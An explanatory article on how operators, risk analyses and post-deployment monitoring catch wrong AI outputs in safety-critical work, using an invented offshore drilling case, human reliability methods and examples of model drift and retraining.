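# Detecting Wrong AI Outputs in Safety-Critical Operation: Operators, Risk Assessment and Monitoring After Deployment

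## What it means for an AI error to go undetected

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people, and sometimes act in their place, in work where a mistake can kill, such as drilling for oil, running nuclear plants, reading medical scans, driving and flying. Every such system sometimes produces a wrong output, meaning a prediction, recommendation or action that is incorrect or unsuitable for the situation. A person may notice the error, or equipment may stop the process, before anyone is hurt. The error goes undetected when neither happens in time. How often this occurs depends on the people and the surrounding equipment as well as on the AI system.

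### Bad advice on a drilling rig

The following case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic. A crew is drilling an offshore well. Pumps push a heavy fluid called mud down the drill pipe, and the mud flows back up around the pipe into tanks on the rig, the pits. Its weight keeps gas, oil and water inside the rock. If the mud is too light, fluid from the rock pushes into the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. An AI system estimates the pressure in the rock ahead of the bit and recommends a mud density to the driller, who runs the drilling from a cabin on the rig. The driller is the operator: the person who uses or supervises the AI system while it runs and can act on the process. (The oil industry also uses "operator" for the firm that runs a field. Here that firm is "the company".)

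One night the bit approaches a layer unlike almost anything in the system's training data, the past examples its developers used to build it. The system underestimates the pressure there and recommends keeping the mud as it is. The driller agrees, the bit enters the layer, and gas starts to seep into the well. No alarm sounds, because the software is running as its developers intended and the level in the pits has risen too little to reach the alarm limit.

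Operators should not count on an alarm when an AI is wrong. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report by the assurance company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, describes an algorithm that meets a rare situation missing from its training, with no guarantee that the system around it raises an alarm. According to Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, everything then depends on whether personnel can tell from the rest of the information that something is wrong. Sometimes an alarm cannot reach the driller at all. On one Norwegian rig, outside suppliers' applications had no access to the drilling software's alarm system, and the crew depended on phone calls from shore, according to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022).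 AI is already used on such rigs. World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) describes cameras and software that check the rock fragments coming up with the mud for early signs of an unstable well.

### From wrong output to accident

Markussen and colleagues draw the path from an AI fault to an accident as a bowtie, a diagram with causes on the left, an unwanted event in the middle and consequences on the right. Both sides have barriers, which are technical, operational or organisational measures that stop a fault from growing into an accident. The unwanted event in their diagram is the unsafe state of the operation. This comes later than the wrong output, so there is a chance to catch the error before the well is in danger.

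| Stage | On the rig | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The system underestimates the pressure ahead | A check that flags unfamiliar data or high uncertainty; a second estimate from a method without AI |
| Operator's decision | The driller accepts the advice and drills on | The driller's own doubt, if the advice does not fit the recent behaviour of the well |
| Unsafe process state | Gas enters the well | Rising return flow and pit level; an alarm or automatic function with its own sensors |
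| Accident | Gas reaches the rig and may ignite | Closing the well before the gas arrives; after that, crews can only limit the harm |

If the crew catches the error before the bit reaches the layer, they can simply make the drilling mud heavier. A second pressure estimate may expose the error, unless both methods use the same bad measurements.

When gas enters a well, signs of it appear in the drilling process itself. *DataDRILL* (2024), a work on pressure prediction and kick detection, includes a simulated kick in which the return flow climbed to 100% about ten feet below the starting depth and the volume in the pits rose markedly. The drilling run lasted 13 to 15 minutes, so a driller may have only minutes to react. A driller who suspects a kick can stop the pumps and watch whether the well keeps flowing. This is independent detection, which means noticing an unsafe state from information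 that does not pass through the AI system or share its faults. The signs in the simulated kick were large, but Markussen and colleagues warn that small deviations are hard for people to spot however much they know, and that this becomes a problem when safety margins are also small.

If the driller does nothing, the gas expands as it rises and pushes mud out of the well, which lightens the column of mud holding back the rest of the gas. The driller can still close the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well. An incident described in the trade magazine Offshore shows how serious the consequences can be. Water and about 930 kg of gas came up on the Deepsea Bollsta rig while the crew was cutting steel casing to plug a well. One of the 114 people aboard suffered minor injuries, and Havtil concluded that the gas might have ignited under slightly different circumstances.

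The number of barriers in the table can overstate the protection they give, because several of them start only when somebody notices the problem. A driller who sees nothing wrong has no reason to use an override (the operator's rejection or reversal of an automated decision, including taking manual control). An override is also not independent if it runs on the same hardware as the AI algorithm, as Markussen and colleagues point out. They expect detection, especially by humans, to be the main challenge in many uses of AI. The safety standards credit a barrier that a human has to activate with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

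### Advice, control and safety functions

An advisory system gives the operator information or a recommendation and leaves the action to the operator. A control system acts on the process, for example by adjusting drill speed or a valve opening. A safety system monitors for dangerous conditions and brings the process to a safe state, usually by shutting it down. Software in a safety function has to meet strict rules for design and testing. Ordinary control functions have looser rules, and advisory systems have few established standards. Markussen and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to enter offshore safety functions soon and expect it to appear first in advisory systems.

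The drilling adviser's lack of connection to the pumps or valves is partly reassuring, because the rig's ordinary instruments can still show the kick. An AI system inside the control function would leave the driller with less independent information, because one software fault could disrupt both the control of the process and the readings on the screen. If an automatic safety function measures the right quantity, such as a pressure with a known safe limit, it can shut the process down whatever caused the excursion, so the quality of the advice matters much less.

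The drilling case has no such function. The wrong recommendation acts through the driller, who chooses the mud, decides whether to drill on, and forms an expectation of what the instruments should show next. A driller who expects normal pressure has a reason to treat a slightly higher pit level as noise. Markussen and colleagues warn that in drilling and lifting operations, the operator may find bad advice hard to detect, so nobody activates the emergency functions. Advice can also do harm more slowly. If an AI system supports longer intervals between maintenance jobs or equipment tests, a dangerous fault can go undetected for longer.

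The DNV report's preventive barriers include limiting AI to an advisory role, so that people take part in critical decisions. But the report later explains why those people may fail as an independent barrier. Having a human make the decision therefore protects against a bad recommendation only to the extent that the person is likely to notice it is bad.

### How a competent operator can miss it

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have names for the ways this goes wrong.

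Operators have situation awareness when they notice the relevant signs, understand what they mean together, and foresee what comes next. A driller who sees the pit level rise but mistakes it for an ordinary fluctuation lacks situation awareness. The problem is older than AI. In *Everything was fine*, Roberts, Flin and Cleland (2015) used a model of drillers' situation awareness to examine why the crew of the Deepwater Horizon wrongly concluded that their well was stable.

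Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence supports. If the advice is right 99 times in 100, it is sensible for a driller to usually follow it, but still following it when the return flow points to a kick shows automation bias. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice despite available evidence against it. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning. In the drilling case, keeping the light mud despite signs of rising pressure would be an error of commission, and leaving the well open because no alarm has sounded would be an error of omission.

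An operator is out of the loop when they have only been watching the process and no longer know it well enough to step in. Drillers described something close to this in 2022, when they told the Norwegian auditors that they were losing their "feel" for the well.

A fair assessment of an operator needs two numbers, because an operator who rejected every recommendation would miss no errors. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepts or fails to notice. The other number is how often the operator rejects a correct output, which is called false doubt. On a rig, false doubt wastes time and can also be dangerous. A driller who needlessly makes the mud heavier, for example, may crack the rock.

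Markussen and colleagues argue that, for someone who has to judge from raw measurements, deep insight into the process is in most cases far more valuable than insight into the algorithm. This is an engineering judgement, and they offer no experiment to support it, but it fits the driller's case because the driller can see that the well is flowing without knowing why the pressure estimate was low.

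### One output tonight, a thousand by next month

The driller has to judge the current recommendation immediately, while the company has to know how often the system is wrong and whether that share is growing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the driller's task real-time oversight and the company's systemic oversight. It adds a third layer, compliance oversight, for people who enforce regulations and contracts. Systemic oversight often uses data from days or weeks and ends in retraining or redesign. The paper notes that some signs of trouble emerge only in aggregate.

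The driller cannot do the company's job from the cabin because single recommendations provide little evidence of a change in the error rate. Suppose field conditions have drifted away from the training data, and the driller thinks the error rate is equally likely to have stayed at 1% or risen to 2%. If the next recommendation is correct, the probability that the rate has doubled falls from 50% to 49.7%. If it is wrong, the probability rises to 67%, so a single error is only a hint. Over a thousand recommendations, the expected number of errors is 10 at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If errors occur independently, a system still at the old rate would produce 20 or more in only about one in 300 such batches. But at one recommendation an hour, around the clock, a thousand recommendations take six weeks.

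The company knows that 2% of the outputs are wrong, but not which ones, so this knowledge doesn't help the driller decide whether to trust a particular output.

But the two tasks depend on each other, because someone has to establish which outputs were wrong before anyone can count them. Suppose the company's only record is a log of the errors that drillers catch. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the drillers miss one in five errors, the log gains 8 entries per thousand outputs and 2 errors go undetected. If the error rate then doubles and the drillers, used to a reliable system, come to miss three in five, the log still gains 8 entries per thousand outputs, but 12 errors go undetected. To notice this change, the company has to check outputs against what happened in the well, including outputs that nobody questioned. These checks are part of follow-up in operation, which covers the checking,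 maintenance, retraining and incident review of a system after it enters service.

### Where the two claims come from

DNV's December 2024 report, *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries*, raises both concerns, that the operator may not notice an error and that the system needs continuing attention. Havtil, the regulator, commissioned the report to learn more about the risks of AI in Norwegian petroleum operations, especially the risk of major accidents, and to find out whether existing regulations were adequate. The report concludes that they are, if companies apply them correctly. More than 15 DNV experts searched the research literature, reviewed regulations and standards, and assessed how the industry already uses barriers to manage software risk. Havtil was still dealing with the subject in February 2026, when it ordered the oil company Vår Energi to draw up criteria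 for testing and using automated drilling technology.

Section 5.6 of the report lists faults particular to AI, including models that deteriorate as conditions change, poor or biased data, and overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training data and does badly on anything new. The section gives three reasons for listing them. A risk analysis should take these faults into account when it assesses how far an operator, or independent software, can detect that an AI result is incorrect or inappropriate. Designers need to know the faults to make an AI system as robust as they can. The faults also show why a system with AI will usually need more follow-up in service than a system without it. Section 5.7 gives reasons to doubt the operator. It draws on decades of human-factors research, including studies of automated cars and ferries, and concludes that the more capable and reliable a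 system becomes, the less likely its operator is to take manual control in a critical situation.

These arguments come from engineering practice and other people's studies. Markussen and colleagues did not measure a miss rate on a rig or compare the upkeep of AI systems with that of conventional software. They describe failing to notice an unsafe state as an old problem of automation that AI can sometimes make worse. They focus on barriers because their commission concerned the safety of people and the environment, and they say a report on reliability and value creation would have had a different structure.

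## How the risk of an undetected error is calculated

Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by following the path that leads to it and multiplying the chances along the way. When an operator is supposed to catch an AI system's errors, the calculation looks like this:

accidents per year = outputs per year × chance that an output is wrong × miss rate × chance that the remaining barriers fail

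Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 recommendations a year, and 1% of them are wrong. The operator misses 10% of the wrong recommendations, and the automatic shutdown that backs up the operator fails 1% of the time. Of the 10 wrong recommendations a year, 1 gets past the operator, which leads to an average of 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century. If the operator misses 40% instead, 4 get past and the average rises to 0.04 accidents a year, or one every 25 years, even though the AI system is just as accurate.

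Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The miss rate covers only wrong outputs, so how often the operator agrees with the system overall is a poor guide to it. The 1% for the shutdown has to hold in situations where the AI system was wrong and the operator didn't notice, which may be more unusual than those in which the crew tests the shutdown. The example is pessimistic in one way, because it treats every missed error as dangerous when many would do no harm.

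A more accurate AI system can increase the calculated accident rate. Suppose developers halve the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the operator, seeing fewer errors, starts to miss 40% of them instead of 10%. Accidents then double, from 0.01 to 0.02 a year. Experiments are needed to find out whether real operators relax that much. The accident rate also depends heavily on the shutdown. Without it, at the original 1% error rate, an operator who misses 10% of errors would have one accident a year, and an operator who misses 40% would have four.

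### What an analyst may claim

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when a hazard arises. Functional safety standards limit the numbers an analyst can use in such a calculation, and they grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 1, the lowest grade, a function may fail between 1 and 10 of every 100 times it is needed. Markussen and colleagues report two limits from the standards that matter for AI.

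One limit applies to the function that controls a hazardous process. If its supplier has not developed it to a SIL or something similar, the analyst must assume that it will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. The other limit applies to barriers that a human has to activate. The standards cap their risk reduction factor at 10, so the analyst assumes that such a barrier fails at least one time in ten.

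Under these limits, the calculation starts with at least 0.1 dangerous control function faults a year, and the operator can reduce that to 0.01 at best. A company that wants to claim fewer than one accident in a hundred years also needs another safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown. If the shutdown fails 1% of the time, the company could claim one accident in 10,000 years. Companies often judge such results with a risk matrix, a grid of an event's probability against its severity. Markussen and colleagues point out that a barrier that depends on the operator moves the estimate by only one level in their example matrix, which may not be enough if the consequences are serious.

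A risk reduction factor of 10 corresponds to a miss rate of 10%, provided that the operator acts in time on every error they notice. At a miss rate of 40%, the factor is 2.5. An analyst who enters 10 because the standards allow it may therefore overstate the operator's risk reduction by a factor of four.

Control functions are treated strictly because analysts do not calculate the probability of a software failure, even for safety functions. For safety functions, they rely on strict design and testing rules and treat this probability as negligible compared with that of random hardware failures. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism, but nobody has agreed on a better method. A supplier of ordinary control software has not followed those rules, so it cannot use the simplification.

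Aircraft, car and railway suppliers often have no other barrier that could reduce the risk enough, so they develop the control function itself to a high integrity level. This is expensive, and few people in Norway have experience with it. Some offshore operations cannot rely on a shutdown either. For example, a drilling rig may use computer-controlled thrusters to stay over the well, and it would drift if everything were switched off. Another control function has to take over, and often a person has to notice the problem and make the switch, so the factor of 10 applies again. Markussen and colleagues therefore think that a company introducing AI may have to activate a safety function automatically instead of relying on a person, and install more sensors to do so.

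The ten-year limit covers control functions, so it does not directly apply to an AI adviser. But the adviser in the example gives 10 wrong outputs a year, which is far above that limit.

### When one fault defeats two checks

The calculation so far gives the operator the same chance of catching an error whatever its cause. Suppose instead that 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations a year come from weaknesses in the model, while the instruments work properly. The driller misses 10% of these, or 0.8 a year. The other 2 come from a pressure sensor that reads too low. The AI system and the driller's screen use the same sensor reading, so nothing looks odd and the driller misses both errors. The total is 2.8 missed errors a year instead of 1.

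If the automatic shutdown has its own sensors, the result is 0.028 accidents a year, nearly three times the original estimate. If it uses the same faulty sensor, it fails both times and the result is about 2 accidents a year, some 200 times the original estimate. A company that had measured a 10% miss rate in a simulator with fault-free instruments would have had no warning of this increase. Markussen and colleagues cite such shared faults as the reason monitoring process measurements cannot reveal every unsafe condition.

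The separate miss rates of a person and an AI system don't determine how often both miss the same hazard. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI system can still be useful as a second checker in a laboratory. For a researcher who misses 20% of hazards and an AI system that misses 30%, Radpour multiplies the two rates and concludes that both miss only 6%. But these rates allow any answer from 0%, if the AI system catches everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it catches none of it.

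Radpour expects a person's errors and a language model's errors to be largely uncorrelated, because the model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision, but gives no measurement of the correlation. Radpour also considers correlated errors the most dangerous case, such as when a person defers uncritically to a wrong output. Radpour's AI system is meant to catch what the person overlooked, whereas the driller has to catch the AI system's errors.

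Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty with people who check each other's work. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). Two tasks can fail together because of stress or because the same expectation affects both. When one person checks another's work, Swain and Guttmann call full independence between the two people "most unusual". They also consider complete dependence unlikely, so the dependence is usually partial.

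The method divides this range into five levels, each with a formula. Let k be the chance that the second person fails when the first person's failure has no influence. Suppose the driller misses one in ten wrong recommendations, and a colleague on shore checks the same recommendations. If the colleague would also miss one in ten when working independently, k is 0.1.

| Dependence | Chance that the colleague misses what the driller missed | With k = 0.1 | Chance that both miss it |
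|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

An analyst who assumes independence expects the colleague to reduce missed errors tenfold, but at high dependence the reduction is less than twofold. The analyst can apply the same formulas to an operator who checks an AI system by treating the wrong output as the first person's failure. In the original example, the miss rate then rises from 10% to 14.5%, 23%, 55% or 100% at low, moderate, high or complete dependence, and the accident frequency rises from 0.01 to as much as 0.1 a year. This is only an analogy, because Swain and Guttmann designed the formulas for human tasks in nuclear plants.

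Even there, the formulas have a weak foundation. They all move the chance of failure part of the way from k to certainty, by 5% of the distance for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that nobody documented a technical basis for these percentages. The handbook recommended revising them once better data existed, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged how much they had relied on their own judgement, and they told analysts to use real data instead of the model wherever it was available.

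Yang and Park tried to estimate the percentages from an experiment. Students carried out a reactor start-up on a simplified simulator, and the researchers counted how often a student who had failed one step also failed a later one. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. If a fraction f of those who failed the first step also failed the second, the degree of dependence is (f − k) / (1 − k). They set k to 0.001, a standard value from another method.

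In the eight pairs of steps listed, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, so even the lowest was above the handbook's moderate level. But each figure is based on only one or two students who failed both steps. The list omits pairs in which no student failed both, so it doesn't show how often dependence was absent. The preliminary analysis also found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the control interface. If that result holds up, it would support giving a checker a separate display, but the statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation.

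The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since published a different model of dependence, which starts from how the first failure changes the situation in which people carry out later actions. This model fits the driller's case quite well, because accepting a low pressure estimate changes how the driller interprets later signals.

### The operator as a detector

In signal detection theory, an operator's miss rate varies with two things, sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold is how suspicious the operator has to be before rejecting an output.

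The standard model assumes that every output produces some level of suspicion in the operator, who doubts the output if suspicion reaches a threshold. Wrong outputs produce more suspicion on average, but the groups overlap because some wrong outputs look plausible and some correct ones look strange. The model represents the groups as two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. A wrong output below the threshold is a miss, and a correct output above it is a false doubt. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

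An operator who overrides 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones has a d′ of about 2.5. If 1% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, this operator overrides 8 of the 10 wrong outputs and about 50 of the 990 correct ones. Only 8 of roughly 58 overrides, or 14%, are therefore right. The operator is fairly good at the job, but most overrides are needless because wrong outputs are so rare. If only one in 1,000 outputs were wrong, fewer than 2% of the same operator's overrides would be right.

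People around this operator mostly see wasted time. If their complaints lead the operator to doubt only 1% of correct outputs, with the same sensitivity, the share of overrides that are right rises from 14% to about 36%. But the share of wrong outputs caught falls from 80% to 56%, and with the shutdown from the first example, the accident frequency more than doubles, from 0.02 to 0.044 a year. A company that judges operators by the share of their overrides that are right therefore rewards this change, even though the operator misses more errors.

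The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the operator should override when the evidence favours "wrong" over "correct" by more than this factor:

odds that an output is correct × cost of a false doubt ÷ cost of a miss

When 1% of outputs are wrong, the odds that an output is correct are 99 to 1. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false doubt, the factor is 1, and the operator should override as soon as the evidence is more probable given an error than given a correct output. With a d′ of 2.5, the operator then misses about 11% of errors. If the system improves to one error in 1,000 outputs and the relative harms stay the same, the factor rises to about 10 and the miss rate at the best threshold to about 38%.

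A sensible operator would therefore miss a larger share of errors when the system is more reliable, and only the misses beyond that share are automation bias. In this example, missed errors still fall, from about 1.1 to 0.4 per 1,000 outputs. That is only about a threefold drop, although the system makes one-tenth as many errors. An analyst who applied the old miss rate to the new system would expect a tenfold drop.

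Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. If an additional measurement raised d′ from 2.5 to 3.5, the operator could catch 97% of wrong outputs while still doubting only 5% of correct ones. The measurement has to be independent of the AI system's sensors. When a shared sensor is at fault, the operator's sensitivity to the resulting errors may be close to zero, and changing the threshold would not help.

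### The numbers nobody has

Even before AI, it was hard to calculate how likely software was to produce a wrong output. An analyst can estimate this by counting errors in past records, but the count covers only the conditions in those records, and the dangerous errors may come from other conditions. Markussen and colleagues state that no agreed method exists for calculating how likely software is to contain a serious weakness, or how likely the inputs that would expose it are to occur in operation. Testers cannot try every combination and sequence of inputs, and software that has run for years without trouble may still fail on a combination it has never received.

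Safety analysts can estimate the miss rate using human reliability analysis. Most of its methods start from a standard failure probability for a type of task, then adjust it for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the displays. One widely used method, SPAR-H, starts from 0.001 for an ordinary action, the value that Yang and Park used for k. Using 0.001 as the miss rate in the first example would give 0.0001 accidents a year, a hundredth of the lowest rate an analyst could claim under the tenfold limit. That value is for carrying out an action, which is a different task from noticing that a plausible recommendation is wrong. But the example shows how much the result can depend on which task type the analyst picks.

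None of the existing task types fits the supervision of AI well. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, say that analysts could partly account for an AI system through existing factors, such as those for software quality, task complexity and training. However, the numbers attached to these factors were chosen without AI in mind. If analysts keep using methods of this kind, Skogstad and colleagues would ideally create new task types and factors for AI.

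Skogstad and colleagues are most concerned about jobs in which a person rarely acts but must take control when something goes wrong. They warn that an analyst can easily be too optimistic about such jobs. The operator may gradually slip out of the loop as the system improves, and a single number cannot represent that change. The analysis also soon goes out of date if the AI system keeps learning in service. They base this on their experience and on interviews, and did not test a method against real operators.

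Bye (2026), who works on nuclear control rooms at the Norwegian institute IFE, is more confident about the existing methods. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye argues that most modern methods start from what the human has to do, so analysts can still use them when the technology changes. On this view, AI may not add any failure modes to those automation already brought. But Bye asks whether people will still be able to step in after long periods of only monitoring.

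Bye gives a reason to keep the methods, and Skogstad and colleagues explain why the methods' current numbers may be wrong for AI. The two positions are compatible, but an analyst could accept both and still not know whether to enter 10% or 40% for the driller.

Engineers can design the system so that the calculation depends less on the missing numbers. Bye suggests confining an AI component to limited inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it for exactly that use, and placing conventional safety systems behind it. The safety claim can then rest on those systems. He contrasts AI engineers who describe answers as correct 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. If both figures are chances per answer, the failure rate must fall by a factor of 60,000, from 6% to one in a million. A human-activated barrier can reduce the risk by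 at most a factor of 10, so other measures must reduce it by a further factor of at least 6,000.

### Risk when the data are thin

The Norwegian oil company Equinor has a framework for AI and major accidents that uses no numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) describes the first step, which is to identify the role an AI application plays among the safety barriers. The application may be a technical barrier itself, for example if it shuts down equipment during an emergency. It may monitor the condition of other technical barriers. Or it may help people with safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the state of a plant when the control room is flooded with alarms.

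An application that diagnoses the plant affects the miss rate, and one that monitors or operates a shutdown affects the chance that the remaining barriers fail. If a company uses the same AI system for both, a single fault can worsen two factors in the calculation at once, as the shared pressure sensor did.

For each use, Ringstad and colleagues then look for weaknesses in the technology, in how people work with it, and in the organisation, such as unclear responsibilities or no budget for maintaining the model. They object to risk assessments that test a model in laboratory-like conditions and leave out the plant around it. They also criticise approaches that treat the operator as the ultimate barrier and assume that human oversight will work. A company can use the framework to decide where to look for weaknesses, but not to determine whether the risk is low enough. Ringstad and colleagues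 say that practical tools still have to be developed.

Havtil defines risk as the consequences of an activity with the associated uncertainty, which is broader than a frequency. Ringstad and colleagues use a similar description by the risk researcher Terje Aven, which covers the specified consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them, and the knowledge behind both. The NRC, as quoted by Bye, usually asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. An analyst can answer those questions with a single probability, but under the broader definition the analyst also has to say how good the basis for that probability is.

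This makes little difference when data are plentiful, but it can change the decision when they are thin. If one company has found 300 errors in 30,000 outputs and another has found 3 in 300, both would enter 1% in the calculation. But a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.1% for the first company and about 0.2% to 2.9% for the second. Both intervals also assume that future outputs will resemble past ones, which might not be true if the company encounters a new kind of rock.

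If the second company also knows only that its operators miss between 10% and 40% of errors, the result of the first example can be anywhere from one accident in about 500 years to one in about nine years. "Once a century" falls within that range but poorly describes what the company knows.

Each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Markussen and colleagues note that Havtil requires companies to have acceptance criteria and use them, but does not set the limits. For ordinary equipment, shared technical standards keep safety levels similar across the industry. The petroleum industry had no such guidelines for AI when Markussen and colleagues wrote, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same system from the same evidence.

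A company that cannot narrow the range can still lower it without knowing the operators' miss rate. For example, a second automatic shutdown that shares no faults with the first and fails one time in ten would cut the worst case from one accident in nine years to one in about 86 years.

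## Why learned systems need more follow-up than conventional software

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from examples. Developers choose the general form of a model, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Markussen and colleagues expect learned systems to need more follow-up in operation, but they did not measure the extra work. Their claim therefore depends on their reasons, some of which apply to all software.

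### What the two have in common

A conventional program can also contain an unnoticed fault for years, until, for example, two valves close in an order that nobody tested. Markussen and colleagues point out that faults can even enter before anyone writes code, for example when engineers misunderstand the physical process. The program then applies a wrong rule exactly as specified and, as in the driller's cabin, no alarm sounds.

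Maintenance is risky for conventional software too. Modifications quite often have unwanted side effects, partly because the flow of data inside a program can hide how one part depends on another. An unmodified program can also become wrong. For example, an alarm limit set for one well may be too high for the next.

### No line to correct

When a test exposes a fault in a conventional program, a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines and correct them. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why this fails for a neural network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network has many parameters, and nobody knows what each one means. If it labels a cat as a dog, a programmer can't correct the line that defines a cat, because there isn't one. A single mistake also doesn't show that the network is defective, since developers expect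 some wrong answers from any such system, so testers have to count how often it is wrong.

Without a written rule, later changes are also harder to judge. If a company replaces a pressure sensor, an engineer can read the rule in a conventional program and check whether it suits the new sensor. A learned model may depend on some quirk of the old sensor that was present throughout the training data, and the company may discover this only by comparing the model's outputs with what actually happens.

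### Three ways for conditions to drift

A model learns from past conditions, and drift is a change over time that can make it less accurate. Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2022), in *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications*, describe drift with a standard formula. If x stands for the inputs and y for the correct answer, the probability of seeing a particular pair at time t is

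p_t(x, y) = p_t(x) × p_t(y | x)

The first factor is how often the inputs occur, and the second is how likely each answer is for given inputs. Either can change.

Their example is the virtual flow meter, a program that uses a well's pressures, temperatures and valve opening to estimate how much oil, gas and water it produces. Companies often use it as a backup for a physical meter. As the reservoir empties, the pressure falls, and engineers keep production steady by further opening the choke, the valve that controls the flow. The model's inputs then drift toward combinations of low pressure and wide opening that were rare or absent in its training data.

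Sand causes a different problem by wearing down equipment in the well, so the same pressures and valve opening now produce a different flow. The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, so the model can be wrong even on inputs it handled well before.

Accuracy can also change when familiar conditions become more or less common. Wiesbrock's network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so it scores 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% at the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany. Wiesbrock's main concern is software that detects obstacles in front of trains. Suppose such a detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 85% of the time in fog. If a railway moves it from a line where one journey in ten is foggy to one where half are, its error rate rises from 6% to 10%, although the detector is no worse in either kind of weather. In the formula,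 the change in how often fog occurs is also a change in p_t(x).

It can be hard to tell whether the inputs have changed or the relation between inputs and answers has. Hotvedt and colleagues illustrate this with the straight-line relation y = x + b, where the average answer y rises by 3 whether the average input x or the constant b rises by 3. Someone who looks only at the answers cannot tell the two apart, but the remedies differ. When the inputs have drifted, the old examples are still correct and the model needs more examples from the new range. When sand has worn the equipment, the old examples reflect a relation that no longer holds, and developers may have to discard them.

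Drift affects conventional programs too, but their written rules may already cover the new conditions. For example, a program that calculates the pressure at the bottom of a column of mud from its density and height works at depths nobody has drilled before, while a model that learned the same relation from shallow wells might not.

### Plausible answers to unfamiliar inputs

A network with only the labels cat and dog has to label a picture of a fox as one or the other. Models that estimate quantities have a similar weakness. One of the flow models that Hotvedt and colleagues tested is a neural network built from straight-line pieces. Outside the range of its training data, such a network continues along a straight line, even if the true relation bends. It still returns a flow in the right units, and the number may look ordinary.

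Programmers can guard against strange inputs with a range check, which rejects any value outside set limits. The same check on a learned model's inputs won't catch every unfamiliar one. For example, a low pressure and a wide valve opening may each lie within the limits even though the training data never contained them together.

Companies traditionally monitor whether a system is available, how fast it responds and how many software errors it reports. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that a learned system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. Somebody therefore also has to check whether the predictions are correct, which takes more work than watching for crashes.

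### When retraining breaks something

Developers can respond to drift by retraining the model on newer examples. But the model uses the same parameters for many different cases, so changing them to correct one answer can make others wrong. Suppose the old version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test cases, and retraining fixes 20 of them but breaks 10 that used to be right. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but an operator who has learned where the old version was reliable would not expect the 10 new errors.

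The extreme form is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model adapts so closely to new examples that it does badly on old ones. According to Hotvedt and colleagues, a neural network must adapt enough to follow changes in the well, but not so much that it loses what it had learned. The best balance can change with time.

Engineers normally look for such damage with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check for changed results. In a conventional program, an unexpected difference is a warning. Retraining a learned system may slightly change many outputs, so engineers have to decide which differences matter.

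Some AI systems make the comparison even harder because they can give different outputs for the same input. A large language model, for example, assigns a probability to each possible next word, and many systems then pick one partly by chance. Markussen and colleagues warn that this undermines regression testing and makes such software difficult to maintain. If a system answers a question wrongly one time in 20, a tester would have to ask it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

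### Outputs that change the data

A learned system can also spoil the evidence that people later use to judge it. Suppose a model predicts pump failures from vibration, and the crew replaces every flagged pump before it can fail. Nobody then finds out which warnings were right, and the maintenance records show strong vibration followed by no failure. If developers retrain the model on these records without accounting for the replacements, the new version may learn that strong vibration is harmless.

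Markussen and colleagues list feedback loops of this kind among the sources of bias in AI data. A fixed maintenance schedule also hides failures, because crews replace pumps before they wear out. But the schedule stays the same until an engineer changes it, and the engineer can account for the missing failures. Automatic retraining may change a model without anyone accounting for them.

The company could check whether the warnings are right by inspecting the pumps it removes for signs of damage, follow-up work it would not need to do without the model.

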